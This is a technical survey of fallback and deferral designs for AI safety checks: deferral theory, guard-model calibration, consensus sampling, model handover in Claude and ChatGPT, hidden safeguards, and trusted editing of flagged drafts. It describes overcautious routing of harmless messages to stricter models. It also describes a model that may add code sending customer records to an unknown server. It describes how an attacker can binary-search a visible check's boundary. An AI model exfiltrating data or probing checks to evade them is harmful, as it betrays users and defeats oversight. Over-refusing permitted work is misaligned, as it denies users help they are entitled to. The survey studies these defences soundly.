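In all this work, nothing happens after the classifier declines. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, added a second decision-maker and called the problem learning to defer. They proved that the reject option is the special case of learning to defer in which the second decision-maker does equally well on every input. In their example, a model is bad at detecting a rare, unpigmented form of melanoma. A model with a reject option would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at detecting that form, the model should make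 the prediction despite its uncertainty.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the optimal rule for when the only cost is a wrong answer: defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best guess. They also found a way to train for it. The classifier gets one extra output, "defer", alongside its ordinary labels. Write $a_y$ for the probability it gives the true label, and $a_d$ for the probability it gives deferring. The training loss on each example is

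$$-\log a_y - [\text{expert was right}] \cdot \log a_d,$$

where the bracket is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. Training therefore rewards deferral only on examples that the expert gets right. Mozannar and Sontag proved that minimising this loss over all possible functions gives the optimal rule. Real classifiers come from a narrower family, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that several later losses of this kind lack a corresponding guarantee for such families, even when the family contains a perfect solution. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) extends the theory to several experts, with a function that assigns each input to the most suitable one. A developer that uses different fallback models for different topics faces that version of the problem.

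The training method needs examples where the expert's decision and the right answer are both known. For substitution, that means having both models answer the same requests and judging both answers. A system that flags requests before the primary model writes anything doesn't collect these pairs of answers in normal use, so the developer has to produce them separately.

Model cascades apply the same idea to two AI models. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, proved that the best rule is to defer when

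$$P(\text{second model is right}) - P(\text{first model is right}) > c,$$

where $c$ is the cost of using the second model. If "right" becomes "harmless", the left side is $(1-q)-(1-p) = p-q$. Setting $c = (u_1-u_2)/L$ then gives exactly the condition for substitution derived above. In the worked example, $c$ is 0.0002.

### Why the primary model's risk is not enough

A check that scores only how dangerous the primary model's answer would be gives $p$ but not $q$. The table below shows the best action at two levels of risk, still with $u_1 = 1$, $u_2 = 0.8$ and $L = 1{,}000$.

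| Fallback model's risk | $p$ = 0.05% | $p$ = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the primary model's | Substitute | Substitute |
| Nine tenths of it | Deliver | Refuse |
| Twice as high | Deliver | Refuse |

A rule based only on $p$ has to choose one action for each column, so it will be wrong in some rows. The bottom row is realistic for medical questions, where a weaker model may make more dangerous mistakes.

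Jitkrittum and colleagues showed that a threshold on the first model's confidence can work as well as the optimal rule for handing over. It does so if ranking inputs by how likely the first model is to be right gives the same order as ranking them by how much more likely it is to be right than the second model. This condition holds, for example, if the second model has the same error rate on every input. The threshold can fail if the second model is a specialist, if the labels are noisy, or if the inputs in use differ from those in training.

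One experiment tested the specialist case with image classifiers. The first model had learned all the categories in a standard image collection, and the second had trained on all the dog pictures and a varying share of the others. When the second model had seen all the other pictures too, adding its confidence to the deferral rule helped little. When it had seen only 4% or 2% of them, using both models' confidence was clearly better, because a rule based on the first model's confidence alone kept sending non-dog pictures to the dog specialist.

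A cascade is meant to save computation by not running the second model on every input. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict, from the first model's output, whether the second model would do better. The network helped in all three difficult settings but overfitted its training data in one test. A safety system has to run the fallback model on most flagged requests anyway, so its easier option is to check that model's answer too before choosing between substitution and refusal.

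Recent work on language models shows how much a deferral score can mislead. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) tested cascades on five benchmarks with nine scores. Two-model cascades beat the best affordable single model by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points on average. Allowing more models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and added at most 0.43 points in the others.

Bouchard also derived a formula for how much a score helps compared with sending on the same number of questions at random. For two models, the gain in accuracy, averaged over every possible share of questions sent on, is

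$$\pi_1(1-\pi_1)\left(A_1 - \tfrac12\right) - \pi_2(1-\pi_2)\left(A_2 - \tfrac12\right).$$

Here $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the shares of questions that each model gets right. $A_1$ is the chance that the score ranks a question the first model gets right above one it gets wrong, and $A_2$ is the same for the second model. Suppose the models are right 60% and 80% of the time, and $A_1 = 0.8$. If the score carries no information about the second model, $A_2 = 0.5$ and the gain is 7.2 points. If the score predicts the second model's errors as well as the first's, $A_2 = 0.8$ and the gain drops to 2.4 points. In that case the score mostly measures how hard a question is for both models, so many of the questions handed over are ones the second model also gets wrong.

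A check that triggers substitution should pick out the requests on which the primary model is more dangerous than the fallback model, rather than just measure how dangerous the topic is.

Handing over more often doesn't reliably make up for a weak score. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) varied how many low-confidence items each judge in a chain passed to the next. For three of the five types of error, accuracy peaked when the first judge passed on 20–30% of the items. For another type, every tested amount of deferral made the results worse. These cascades optimise accuracy rather than safety, but substituting too freely could also make a safety system's results worse.

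### When the numbers can't be trusted

The thresholds in the worked example are 0.022% and 0.8%, so the check needs to be accurate at very low probabilities. A score is calibrated if, for example, about 1% of the cases scored at 1% are harmful. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) measured the average gap between guard models' confidence and their accuracy. The smallest gap for any model was 14.4 percentage points on requests and 11.4 on responses. Several models gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence.

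Newer checks are better, but not by enough. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reported a gap of about 8.8 points for its own model, LLaDA-Guard, and 13.8 for Qwen3Guard, even though Qwen3Guard was the best of the tested models at ranking unsafe text above safe text. The 8.8-point gap is 11 times the refusal threshold and about 400 times the delivery threshold. It is an average over all scores, so the error near zero could be much smaller, but these tests don't show whether it is.

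Base rates cause a separate problem. LLaDA-Guard calculates its probabilities as if safe and unsafe texts were equally common. Suppose that in practice 50 of every 10,000 requests are dangerous, and that the primary model would do harm on each of them. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds implied by the score by 50/9,950:

| Score from the check | Actual risk | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005% | Deliver |
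| 50% | 0.5% | Substitute |
| 90% | 4.3% | Refuse |

A developer who used the scores without correcting them would refuse all three requests. The correction also depends on the mix of users, so a threshold that suits a general chatbot could be wrong for a product for security researchers.

A developer can work around miscalibration by using the score only to rank answers. The developer sorts past answers by score, has people label a sample from each range, and uses each range's measured rate of harm as $p$. This works for common harms, but low risks require many more labels. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.022%, reviewers would have to check about 13,500 answers and find none harmful.

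For the worst harms, even that is hopeless. If $L$ is a billion instead of a thousand, the system should stop delivering when $p$ exceeds about 2 in 10 billion, and nobody can measure such a risk. A developer could still try to argue that the risk is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explained what is wrong with relying on that argument: the calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If $A$ is the event that the argument is sound, then

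$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{harm} \mid A)\,P(A) + P(\text{harm} \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

Suppose an analysis puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis is flawed, in which case the risk would be 1 in 10,000. The possibility of a flaw alone adds a risk of 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the original estimate. Finding out whether the analysis is wrong would help more than refining it further, which would hardly change the total.

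The formula for substitution therefore gives little guidance on risks such as engineered pandemics, because small changes in guesses about $p$ and $L$ can justify almost any action. A developer can instead hand over all requests on a subject, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5 with a check covering almost all of biology. This protects against errors in estimating the risk of individual requests, but many harmless requests get a weaker answer.

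### Asking a trusted helper

Some researchers have looked for rules that don't require the system to estimate harm. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that faces a long series of situations. Each time, it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The agent never learns how risky its own actions were. It aims to get through the whole series without a catastrophe, and its chance of doing so is the product of its chances of avoiding one in each round. An agent that is 99.99% safe in each of 10,000 rounds has a 37% chance of getting through them all.

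Their first result is that an agent that asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe over a long enough series, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. In such a case, the possible situations fall into many sections, and the right action in each section is independent of the others. An agent that rarely asks has to guess in most sections. Each wrong guess adds a small risk, and these risks accumulate.

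The positive result needs two assumptions. The mentor's behaviour must come from a class simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where there are no catastrophes. Copying what the mentor did in a similar situation must also be nearly as safe as doing what the mentor would do now. The agent then follows a standard learning algorithm but asks for help whenever the current situation is too far from any in which the mentor took the action it is considering. Plaut and colleagues proved that, as the number of rounds grows, both the extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help go to zero.

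This suggests handing over when a request is unfamiliar, even if it doesn't look dangerous. But the guarantee is of little use for language models because it weakens quickly as situations get more complex. If $n$ numbers describe each situation, the limit on the share of questions falls roughly as $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$ over $T$ rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. After a million rounds, the limit is 10% for $n = 1$, 72% for $n = 10$ and 99.7% for $n = 1{,}000$. Language models typically represent text with thousands of numbers. The agent is also only about as safe as its mentor, and nobody has shown that a fallback model is safe enough for that role.

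*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that can permanently change their surroundings and that need to achieve something as well as avoid disaster. Without outside help, such an agent can't tell whether an untried action leads to lasting success or ruin. With a mentor, the agent's average shortfall in reward and the share of steps on which it asks for help both go to zero over time, but the guarantee again weakens as situations get more complex.

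For longer tasks, the system must also decide when to hand over. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) treats this as an optimal-stopping problem. At each step, a language model estimates its chance of success and passes the task to a stronger model if the estimate falls below a threshold. Waiting gives the model more evidence about whether it needs help. In safety substitution, however, waiting also lets the primary model do more of the dangerous work, so the threshold should be higher than one chosen for task success alone.

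### Answering only where models agree

All the rules so far assume that the developer knows which model is safer. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, dropped that assumption. Their method uses $k$ models, of which at least $s$ are safe, without knowing which ones. It only needs to be able to draw answers from each model and to calculate how likely each model was to write any given answer. It works as follows:

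1. Pick a model at random and have it write an answer $y$.
2. Calculate the probability $P_i(y)$ that each model would have written $y$.
3. Accept $y$ with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ smallest values of $P_i(y)$ divided by the average of all $k$ values.
4. If the answer fails, start again. After $R$ failed rounds, refuse.

With two models and $s = 1$, an answer's chance of acceptance is the smaller of the two models' probabilities of writing it, divided by the average of the two. An answer with probabilities of 2% and 1.5% passes 86% of the time. One with probabilities of 2% and 0.02% passes only 2% of the time, because essentially only one of the models would give it.

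Kalai and colleagues proved that the chance of an unsafe answer is at most $R$ times the average chance for the $s$ safest models. In any one round, the chance of returning a particular answer equals the average of the $s$ smallest probabilities that the models assign to it, which can't be more than the average over the $s$ safest models. Over $R$ rounds, the total chance is at most $R$ times as large. The proof works for any definition of "unsafe", so the definition doesn't have to be specified.

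This method can refuse to answer. If most of the models are safe and the $s$ safe ones have an overlap of $\Delta$ (the probability they share on the same answers), the chance of a refusal after $R$ rounds is at most $(1-\Delta/s)^R$. For three models, two of them safe, with an overlap of 0.2, that is $0.9^R$. Getting it below 1% takes 44 rounds, which raises the limit on risk to 44 times that of the safe models. This is acceptable only if the safe models are extremely unlikely to do harm.

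In one experiment, Kalai and colleagues used three sources of images, one of which hid a credit card number in its pictures. Picking a source at random would give an unsafe picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned no unsafe pictures across 30 prompts, and its refusal rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four rounds. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe pictures could be as high as 12%. The hidden message was also easy to avoid, because the unsafe source assigned its own pictures a probability of 1.

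The method works better against hidden sabotage by one model than against misuse by a user, because a trick that works on all the models may lead them to agree on a harmful answer. It also works poorly for long answers. Even harmless models rarely give much probability to the same long text, so the system would refuse most of the time. When the fallback model is safer because it is less capable, requiring agreement tends to remove the answers that only the primary model could have written, including the harmless ones that people chose it for.

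*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) tries to reduce the refusals. Its algorithm stores the rejected answers and, if every round fails, randomly either refuses or returns one of the stored answers with the highest acceptance scores. The user therefore sometimes gets an answer that failed the agreement test. If the developer knows which model is safer, it seems better to hand the question to that model instead.

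## What passes between the models, and what the user is told

A fallback model may receive only the user's request, or it may also receive a partial answer or hours of an agent's work. What it receives affects how well it can do the job and how much of the primary model's dangerous work it can build on. Anthropic has published its handover procedure in detail for developers.

### From refusal to retry

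When a check flags a request that a developer's program sends to Claude through the API, Anthropic returns a successful response rather than an error. One field lists "refusal" as the reason the model stopped, and another usually lists the policy area: hacking, biology, frontier AI development, extraction of the model's reasoning, or general harms. Software that checks only for errors will miss these refusals, so Anthropic advises developers to log them separately.

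A developer who wants substitution has to ask for it in the original request. The setting "default" lets Anthropic pick the fallback model according to the policy area. The developer can instead list up to three models from Anthropic's permitted fallbacks for the primary model, and the API tries them in order. Naming a model suits a company that has tested its product with that model, while "default" follows Anthropic's recommendations as they change.

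The API then runs the same request on the fallback model and returns a single response. The response names the model that answered and contains a marker showing where one model took over and which policy area caused the switch. If the fallback model also declines, the API tries the next model on the list. If they all decline, the developer receives the last model's refusal.

In Claude's apps, the fallback works without any setup, and users see a notice that the model has switched. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 also mentions some interfaces where the fallback is automatic and nobody can turn it off. The different defaults are reasonable, since someone chatting mostly wants an answer, while a program may depend on how a particular model behaves. But a developer who overlooks the setting leaves users with refusals. The setting is easy to overlook with agents, because it doesn't carry over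 when an agent calls other models to do parts of its task.

### A flag in the middle of an answer

If the check triggers before the primary model has written anything, the fallback model answers the request, and the user may notice a longer wait. If it triggers later, the result depends on whether the developer streams the answer (shows it as the model writes it).

| When the check steps in | What the fallback model starts from | What the finished answer contains |
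|---|---|---|
| Before any output | The request | The fallback model's text |
| During a streamed answer | The request and the text so far | Both models' text |
| During a non-streamed answer | The request | The fallback model's text |

Suppose Fable has written three paragraphs about surviving ovarian cancer when a check flags the fourth. With streaming, the user has already seen those three paragraphs, so the API keeps them and the fallback model continues from there. The fallback model receives the text of the paragraphs but not Fable's private reasoning or the results of any web search Fable ran while writing them. Without streaming, the API omits the three paragraphs, and the fallback model writes a complete answer without receiving them.

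Having the fallback model continue Fable's partial answer to a harmless question is quicker and spares the user an answer that stops mid-sentence. Continuing is riskier when the user has asked for an exploit, because the user keeps whatever Fable wrote before the flag and the fallback model can build on it. A developer who expects dangerous requests therefore has a reason not to stream, although every user then waits longer to see any text.

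Continuing also makes the fallback model build on an opening it didn't write. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had one model write the early turns of a conversation and another write the last one, then compared the result with the second model writing every turn. On a test of following instructions that accumulate over three turns, the switch changed the success rate by between −8 and +13 percentage points, depending on the pair of models. On questions about a passage, the second model sometimes stuck to the first model's earlier answers instead of going back to the passage, which was still available to it.

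Switching from a stronger model to a weaker one often helped, because the weaker model copied a good format. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 handed over to the weaker Haiku 4.5, scores rose by 1.5 and 2.4 points on the two tests, too little to rule out chance. However, these switches came between turns, and a model that takes over mid-paragraph has less room to correct what came before.

On the next turn, the developer's program also has to send back the marker, all the visible text and everything after the marker. It has to drop the primary model's reasoning from before the marker, along with any earlier request to run a tool on the developer's side. It keeps an earlier web search that Anthropic ran if the search returned a result. The fallback model may therefore see a search result on the next turn that it didn't have when it finished the answer.

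### Why the fallback model keeps answering

After a substitution, the API records which model answered. For about an hour, later requests in the same conversation go straight to that model if they allow fallbacks. Anthropic calls this sticky routing and says it does this because the primary model would otherwise predictably decline again on every turn, and the developer would pay for the failed attempts. For this purpose, Anthropic stores only the model's name and a code computed from the conversation so far, not the messages. Sticky routing isn't guaranteed, so the developer's program must be ready for the primary model to answer again at any time.

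Sticky routing can let one false positive affect many answers. If a question about ovarian cancer is wrongly flagged, the weaker model may also handle the user's later request for help with a spreadsheet. In the apps, the user can switch back by hand, but Anthropic warns that the check may flag the conversation again while the original request is still in it. Editing that request often helps. Ending sticky routing would not solve the problem by itself, because the checks read the whole conversation.

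### An agent halfway through a task

Handover is hardest when an agent is in the middle of a long job. In Anthropic's runs of the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1, a flag switched the work from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 for the rest of the attempt. The fallback model receives the files, the conversation, and the record of completed tool calls and their results, but not the refusing model's reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API leaves that reasoning out because no permitted fallback model can read it.

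If the developer keeps sending the full conversation and later returns to the primary model, that model can read both its own earlier reasoning and the fallback model's. In the meantime, the fallback model can see that the primary model changed a file, but perhaps not why or which alternatives it rejected.

Losing the reasoning from earlier turns affects some models much more than others. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, deleted this reasoning from tool-using tasks but kept the actions and results. Across eight open models, the effect ranged from a gain of 3.9 percentage points in task success to a loss of 51.3, and model size didn't explain the difference. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found a much smaller effect in the Qwen models it tested, which did about 2–5% better when they kept their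 earlier reasoning.

In both experiments, each model lost its own reasoning, whereas a fallback model loses another model's reasoning, which it may never have relied on in the same way. But a fallback model also lacks the current turn's reasoning, which Li and colleagues left in place. A developer can't infer from these results how much the missing reasoning would matter and would have to test the actual pair of models.

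In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) stopped a coding agent at 181 points across 75 tasks and had another agent take over. Some successors got only the files, while others also got the full log of the predecessor's work or notes about it. When the successor was the same Qwen model as the predecessor, it typically needed 99 steps with files alone, 53 with a written summary added and 41 with the full log added. Successors with files alone needed the most steps when the predecessor had just reacted to a failed test, because the files don't show what failed or why the code changed.

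*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) is the closest experiment to safety substitution. It switched from a stronger model to a weaker one partway through coding tasks. Keeping the edited files but removing the log of the stronger model's work made the weaker model's results worse in both the Claude and GPT families. Anthropic's handover is closer to the full log than to files alone, so the fallback model should avoid repeating most of the earlier work. But the study's full logs included the stronger model's reasoning, so the results don't show how well a weaker model does with everything except the reasoning.

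Dropping Fable's reasoning also has a safety advantage. If Fable has worked out how to exploit a flaw but hasn't yet written it down, the fallback model must work it out again and may fail. But the fallback model still receives any working code or test results that Fable has saved to files, so dropping the reasoning protects best early in a task, before Fable saves its important findings.

One possible remedy is for the agent to keep short progress notes as it works. KC and Budathoki's structured notes recorded which files had changed, the test results, what was still uncertain and how risky it would be to undo the changes. With these notes, the first prompt was typically about 10,000 characters long, compared with 87,000 for the full log. A check can screen such notes like any other text. The agent would have to write them before any flag, because otherwise the developer would be asking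 the primary model to summarise work that the check had just stopped.

### ChatGPT's safety router

Anthropic notifies users of ordinary fallbacks, but ChatGPT's September 2025 safety router switched models message by message without notifying users. OpenAI said it chose its reasoning models for people in acute distress because they followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

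Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, later described a broader trigger, "sensitive and emotional topics", in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. Turley also said ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, but this helps only people who already suspect a switch, and someone in distress is unlikely to think of asking.

Routing each message separately avoids the main drawback of sticky routing, where one emotional message moves the rest of the conversation to another model. But the tone may change from one reply to the next, and without a notice the user can't tell why. This matters particularly for people who had grown attached to the older GPT-4o and found GPT-5 cold by comparison.

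Users objected to how broadly the router switched models, as well as to not being told when it did. The Decoder reported one user's technical analysis, which found that harmless emotional or personal messages often went to a stricter model called "gpt-5-chat-safety", as did questions about the chatbot's own persona. Critics found this patronising and said it blurred the line between protecting children and restricting everyone. The analysis shows that the router wasn't limited to emergencies, but it doesn't establish how often harmless messages triggered a switch.

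OpenAI soon changed which model took over. *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (OpenAI, October 2025) said that these conversations would now go to GPT-5 Instant, for a faster response, if the user had selected a non-reasoning model or the automatic setting. Speed evidently matters as well as careful reasoning when choosing a fallback model for a person in crisis.

### Anthropic's hidden safeguard

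The hidden safeguard that Anthropic launched with Fable 5 in June 2026 went further, because it made the model's answers about frontier AI development worse without telling the user. The original system card, which Willison (2026) excerpted, listed three possible methods:

- changing the prompt before the model reads it
- using steering vectors, which shift the model's internal activity in a chosen direction
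- fine-tuning a small number of the model's parameters

Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, or 3 requests in 10,000, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible fallback for the same requests, which shows the value of disclosure. The hidden safeguard wasn't strictly substitution, because no second model answered.

The backlash began within hours of the launch on 9 June, and Goldman (2026) collected the reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would use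 its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

Howard's complaint is about who may use the model, so making the restriction visible doesn't address it. Other commentators judged the restriction separately from the decision to hide it. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, a review on the forum LessWrong, accepted that Anthropic had legitimate reasons for the restriction but called hiding it a serious mistake. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction.

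By 10 June, Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. Users would get a notice every time, and developers using the API would get a reason for each refusal. The company updated its system card on 11 June.

### The argument over disclosure

In the statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Anthropic also explained why it hid the safeguard. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while an invisible one can cover a narrower range of requests and produce very few false positives.

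Suppose an attacker probing the check can word a request in 1,000 ways, ordered from blatant to innocent, and the check flags everything more blatant than some point. If every flag brings a notice, the attacker can find that point in ten attempts, because each attempt halves the remaining range. They can then use the most blatant wording that still gets through. To be safe, the developer has to move the boundary until even that wording is harmless to answer, which flags more innocent users. Without notices, the attacker has to judge from the quality of each answer whether the check fired. Real requests don't fall on a single scale, but immediate feedback gives the attacker the same advantage.

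This is a serious argument, and Anthropic did warn that users might see more false positives after the change. But the problem seems to have been temporary. By September 2026, Anthropic listed frontier AI development among the policy areas where it measured few false positives, even though the safeguard was now visible. Anthropic made this measurement itself, and the result may reflect a narrow choice of topics, but it suggests that concealment mainly saved time at launch.

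Concealment was also a weak defence against the people it targeted. Anthropic had announced the policy in its system card, and competing AI developers are well placed to compare Fable's answers with those of other models. A small company or a student would be less likely to notice anything.

One argument against concealment is that a false positive does more harm when the safeguard is hidden. Suppose an engineer asks Fable why a training run keeps failing, and a check wrongly flags the question. With a visible fallback, she knows that a weaker model answered, so she can reword the question, try another product or report the mistake. If the safeguard is hidden, she may follow deliberately poor advice for days and blame her own code. Producing fewer false positives is therefore not enough to show that a hidden safeguard is better.

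Hidden mistakes are also harder to correct, because Anthropic relies partly on user reports to find wrongly blocked requests, and users can't report a block they don't know about. The company's claim of very few false positives would therefore have rested almost entirely on its own testing. Hidden blocks also cast doubt on far more than the 0.03% of requests affected, because anyone who gets a bad answer about machine learning can wonder whether it was deliberate.

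Weakening a model from the inside can also make it malfunction. Anthropic reported that early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model. It said the version it launched didn't increase signs of distress. Substituting another model avoids this risk because the fallback model runs as its developer tested it.

On balance, the case for disclosure is stronger than the case for concealment. Concealment could make sense for a short time against a severe threat, if the check almost never flagged innocent people. Anthropic's hidden safeguard covered ordinary engineering topics such as training infrastructure, where innocent users are common.

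Notice of a switch also has to reach the people who need it. When a company builds a chatbot on Claude, the company's software receives the name of the model that answered through the API, but the company decides whether to tell its customers. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* points out that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded switches in a separate log event rather than in the answer, so people evaluating Fable 5 had to search the logs to find them.

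Even a carefully written program can misidentify the model that wrote an answer. A streamed answer that switches to the fallback model midway begins with the primary model's name, and a turn that sticky routing sends straight to the fallback model has no handover marker. Khraishi and colleagues recommend recording which model wrote each turn, which would also let a developer give users accurate information about the source.

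### Letting the user choose

A developer can also ask the user before switching models. Users of Claude's apps can turn off automatic switching, so that a flag pauses the conversation instead. They can then edit the message and try the same model again, or send it to a less capable model. Anthropic offers the same setting for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Automatic switching is on by default, so users get this choice only if they find the setting.

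OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-5.6, one of its 2026 models. When a request about hacking or biology needs an extra safety check, OpenAI tells users of its coding tool Codex that the check may take time. OpenAI may also offer to retry the request on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model that doesn't go through this check. OpenAI says it "will not silently switch models" through this control. If the user waits and the check finds no problem, the original model's answer continues. If the check finds a problem, OpenAI tells the user that the content can't be shown.

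A Claude user with switching turned off chooses what to do after a flag has already ruled out the primary model's answer to that message, whereas a Codex user chooses while that answer may still arrive, and so is partly deciding whether to wait. Someone with a harmless but difficult question does better to wait. Codex's offer is less useful to people whose recent activity has triggered extra checks on their whole account, because they may face the same delay on every request, including those unrelated to hacking or biology.

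Asking the user before switching models works best when someone is there to reply. A scientist who needs to know exactly which model produced a result may prefer a pause to an automatic switch. But an agent that had to ask while working overnight would stop at the first flag and wait until morning, even if the flag was a mistake. For unattended work, the developer can get the user's consent to a fallback model beforehand and record every switch.

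## Repairing the rejected answer instead of replacing it

To repair a rejected draft, a safer model receives the draft, the user's request, and usually the reason for the flag. The edited answer keeps more of the primary model's work than a substitute would, but less than the original draft. The editor can change any part of the draft, whereas a fallback model that continues a partial answer must build on the existing text. In trusted editing, a weaker model that the developer trusts revises suspect work from a stronger model to preserve part of its value.

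Full replacement keeps the primary model's text away from the user, so editing has to justify the extra risk of keeping some of it. Let $e$ be the chance that the edited answer leads to harm and $u_e$ its usefulness. With $q$, $u_2$ and $L$ again standing for the fallback model's risk, its usefulness and the severity of the harm, editing beats substitution when

$$(e - q)L < u_e - u_2.$$

Suppose the edited answer is worth 0.95, with the earlier values of $u_2 = 0.8$ and $L = 1{,}000$ and a fallback model that has a tenth of the primary model's risk. The edited answer can then be at most 0.015 percentage points riskier than the fallback model's. The editor must therefore remove at least 60% of the draft's risk if the draft has a 0.05% chance of causing harm, and at least 87% if the chance is 0.5%.

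Editing therefore works best for mildly suspicious drafts. *Carolina Guide* (2026) describes an academic policy assistant that makes a similar distinction, automatically correcting drafts with minor violations and rejecting those with major ones.

### A program with one suspicious function

Suppose a company asks for a program that backs up its customer records every night. The primary model writes 300 lines, including a clever way to resume interrupted uploads. A check flags this function:

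```python
def upload(archive):
    send(archive, COMPANY_SERVER)
    send(archive, OTHER_SERVER)
```

The request didn't include a second server. It might belong to a thief, or the model might have added it as a well-intentioned backup.

| Version | What it keeps | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered | The whole program | A stranger may receive the customer records every night |
| Edited, without the last line | Everything else, including the resuming method | Another part of the program may also leak the records |
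| Rewritten by the fallback model | None of the primary model's code | The new program may be less reliable and have bugs of its own |

The edit is tiny and easy to review, but its safety depends on whether the editor understands the other 299 lines. If a function that appears to tidy up old files also copies the archive elsewhere, the edited program still leaks. The check is also less likely to flag the program again, because the edit removed the obvious sign. A cautious editor could replace every function that touches the records or the network, but the more it replaces, the closer it comes to rewriting the program.

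### Models trained to correct drafts

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, trained small models to correct other models' answers. They collected about 27,000 questions and had several open models answer them. GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators then revised the answers to be more helpful, harmless and honest, but left those that already met the standard unchanged.

Each training example contains a question $x$, an original answer $y_o$ and a corrected answer $y_c$. Training minimises the average of

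$$-\log \mu_\phi(y_c \mid y_o, x),$$

where $\mu_\phi$ is the probability that the corrector gives to the corrected answer after reading the question and the draft. Before this stage, the corrector practises on examples where the right output is an exact copy of the draft, which teaches it to leave good text alone. It needs only the draft's text, so one corrector can work with many models, including those whose weights are private.

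Ji and colleagues tested the correctors on 11 models. GPT-4 and human judges compared each corrected answer with the original, and the score is the share of comparisons the correction won minus the share it lost. The corrector with 7 billion parameters averaged +23.8% for harmlessness and +21.9% for helpfulness on two sets of safety-related questions. (The abstract gives 68.9% for helpfulness, which matches the average of the separate scores for empathy and reasoning.)

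On GPT-4's answers, the same corrector had a net score of +26.9% for harmlessness. It could get that score by improving 50 answers in every 100, making 23 worse and leaving 27 about the same, so a good net score doesn't mean that each edit is safe. The benefit was small when the original model was already cautious. For Llama2-70B-Chat, harmlessness rose by only 2.4% and 4.1% on the two sets, and helpfulness fell by 6.6% on one of them.

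A strong model can also revise its own answers. When GPT-4 critiqued its answers and then revised them, its helpfulness score rose by 26.6%, compared with 17.5% when a small outside corrector made the revisions. Its harmlessness score rose by 15.3%, which was less than with the corrector.

When a request is clearly harmful, editing the answer can mean replacing all of it. In one published example, a user asked how to traumatise someone physically without being arrested, and Alpaca-7B listed forms of assault. The corrector replaced the whole list with advice to communicate respectfully.

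Later work varies when the correction happens. The corrector in *Stream Aligner* (2025) copies or rewrites one sentence at a time, and the original model continues from the corrected text. This can stop an early mistake from shaping the rest of the answer, but the original model, whose output is suspect, keeps writing. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) tested GPT-4o as a rewriter of finished answers to questions about images. Rewriting improved safety, but controlling the original model while it wrote worked better and led to fewer rejections.

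An edited answer also needs a new check. *Architecting Fairness-Aware LLM Interactions* (2026) describes a loop in which an editor receives the draft, the guidelines it violated and any earlier revisions, and a judge model checks each new version until one passes. A single revision may miss a violation or introduce another, but an unlimited loop may be too slow and expensive.

Editing doesn't help much when the rejected draft is an unnecessary refusal, because it contains no answer to repair. In that case, *RISA* (2026), a method for correcting both unnecessary refusals and failures to refuse, has the original model write a new answer.

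### Sending an agent's step back

A gate can check each step an agent tries to take, such as changing a booking or running a command, before the step takes effect. In a block-and-revise design, the gate rejects a bad step, gives a reason, and lets the agent try again. The primary model writes the revision, so safety depends on the gate catching any bad revision.

*OSGuard* (2026) applies this approach to agents that operate a computer. The blocked action never runs, so the agent revises it from the same state. After a limited number of retries, the gate in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) blocks the step permanently and sends the full history to a human.

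*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured the downsides of such a gate. The study tested two open models in 2,970 simulated customer service conversations for an airline and a shop. In the gated version, one model played three roles: a planner chose the next move, an actor proposed the action, and a verifier with a copy of the safety rules approved or rejected it. The actor had up to three attempts per turn. "Safe success" means finishing the task without breaking any rule.

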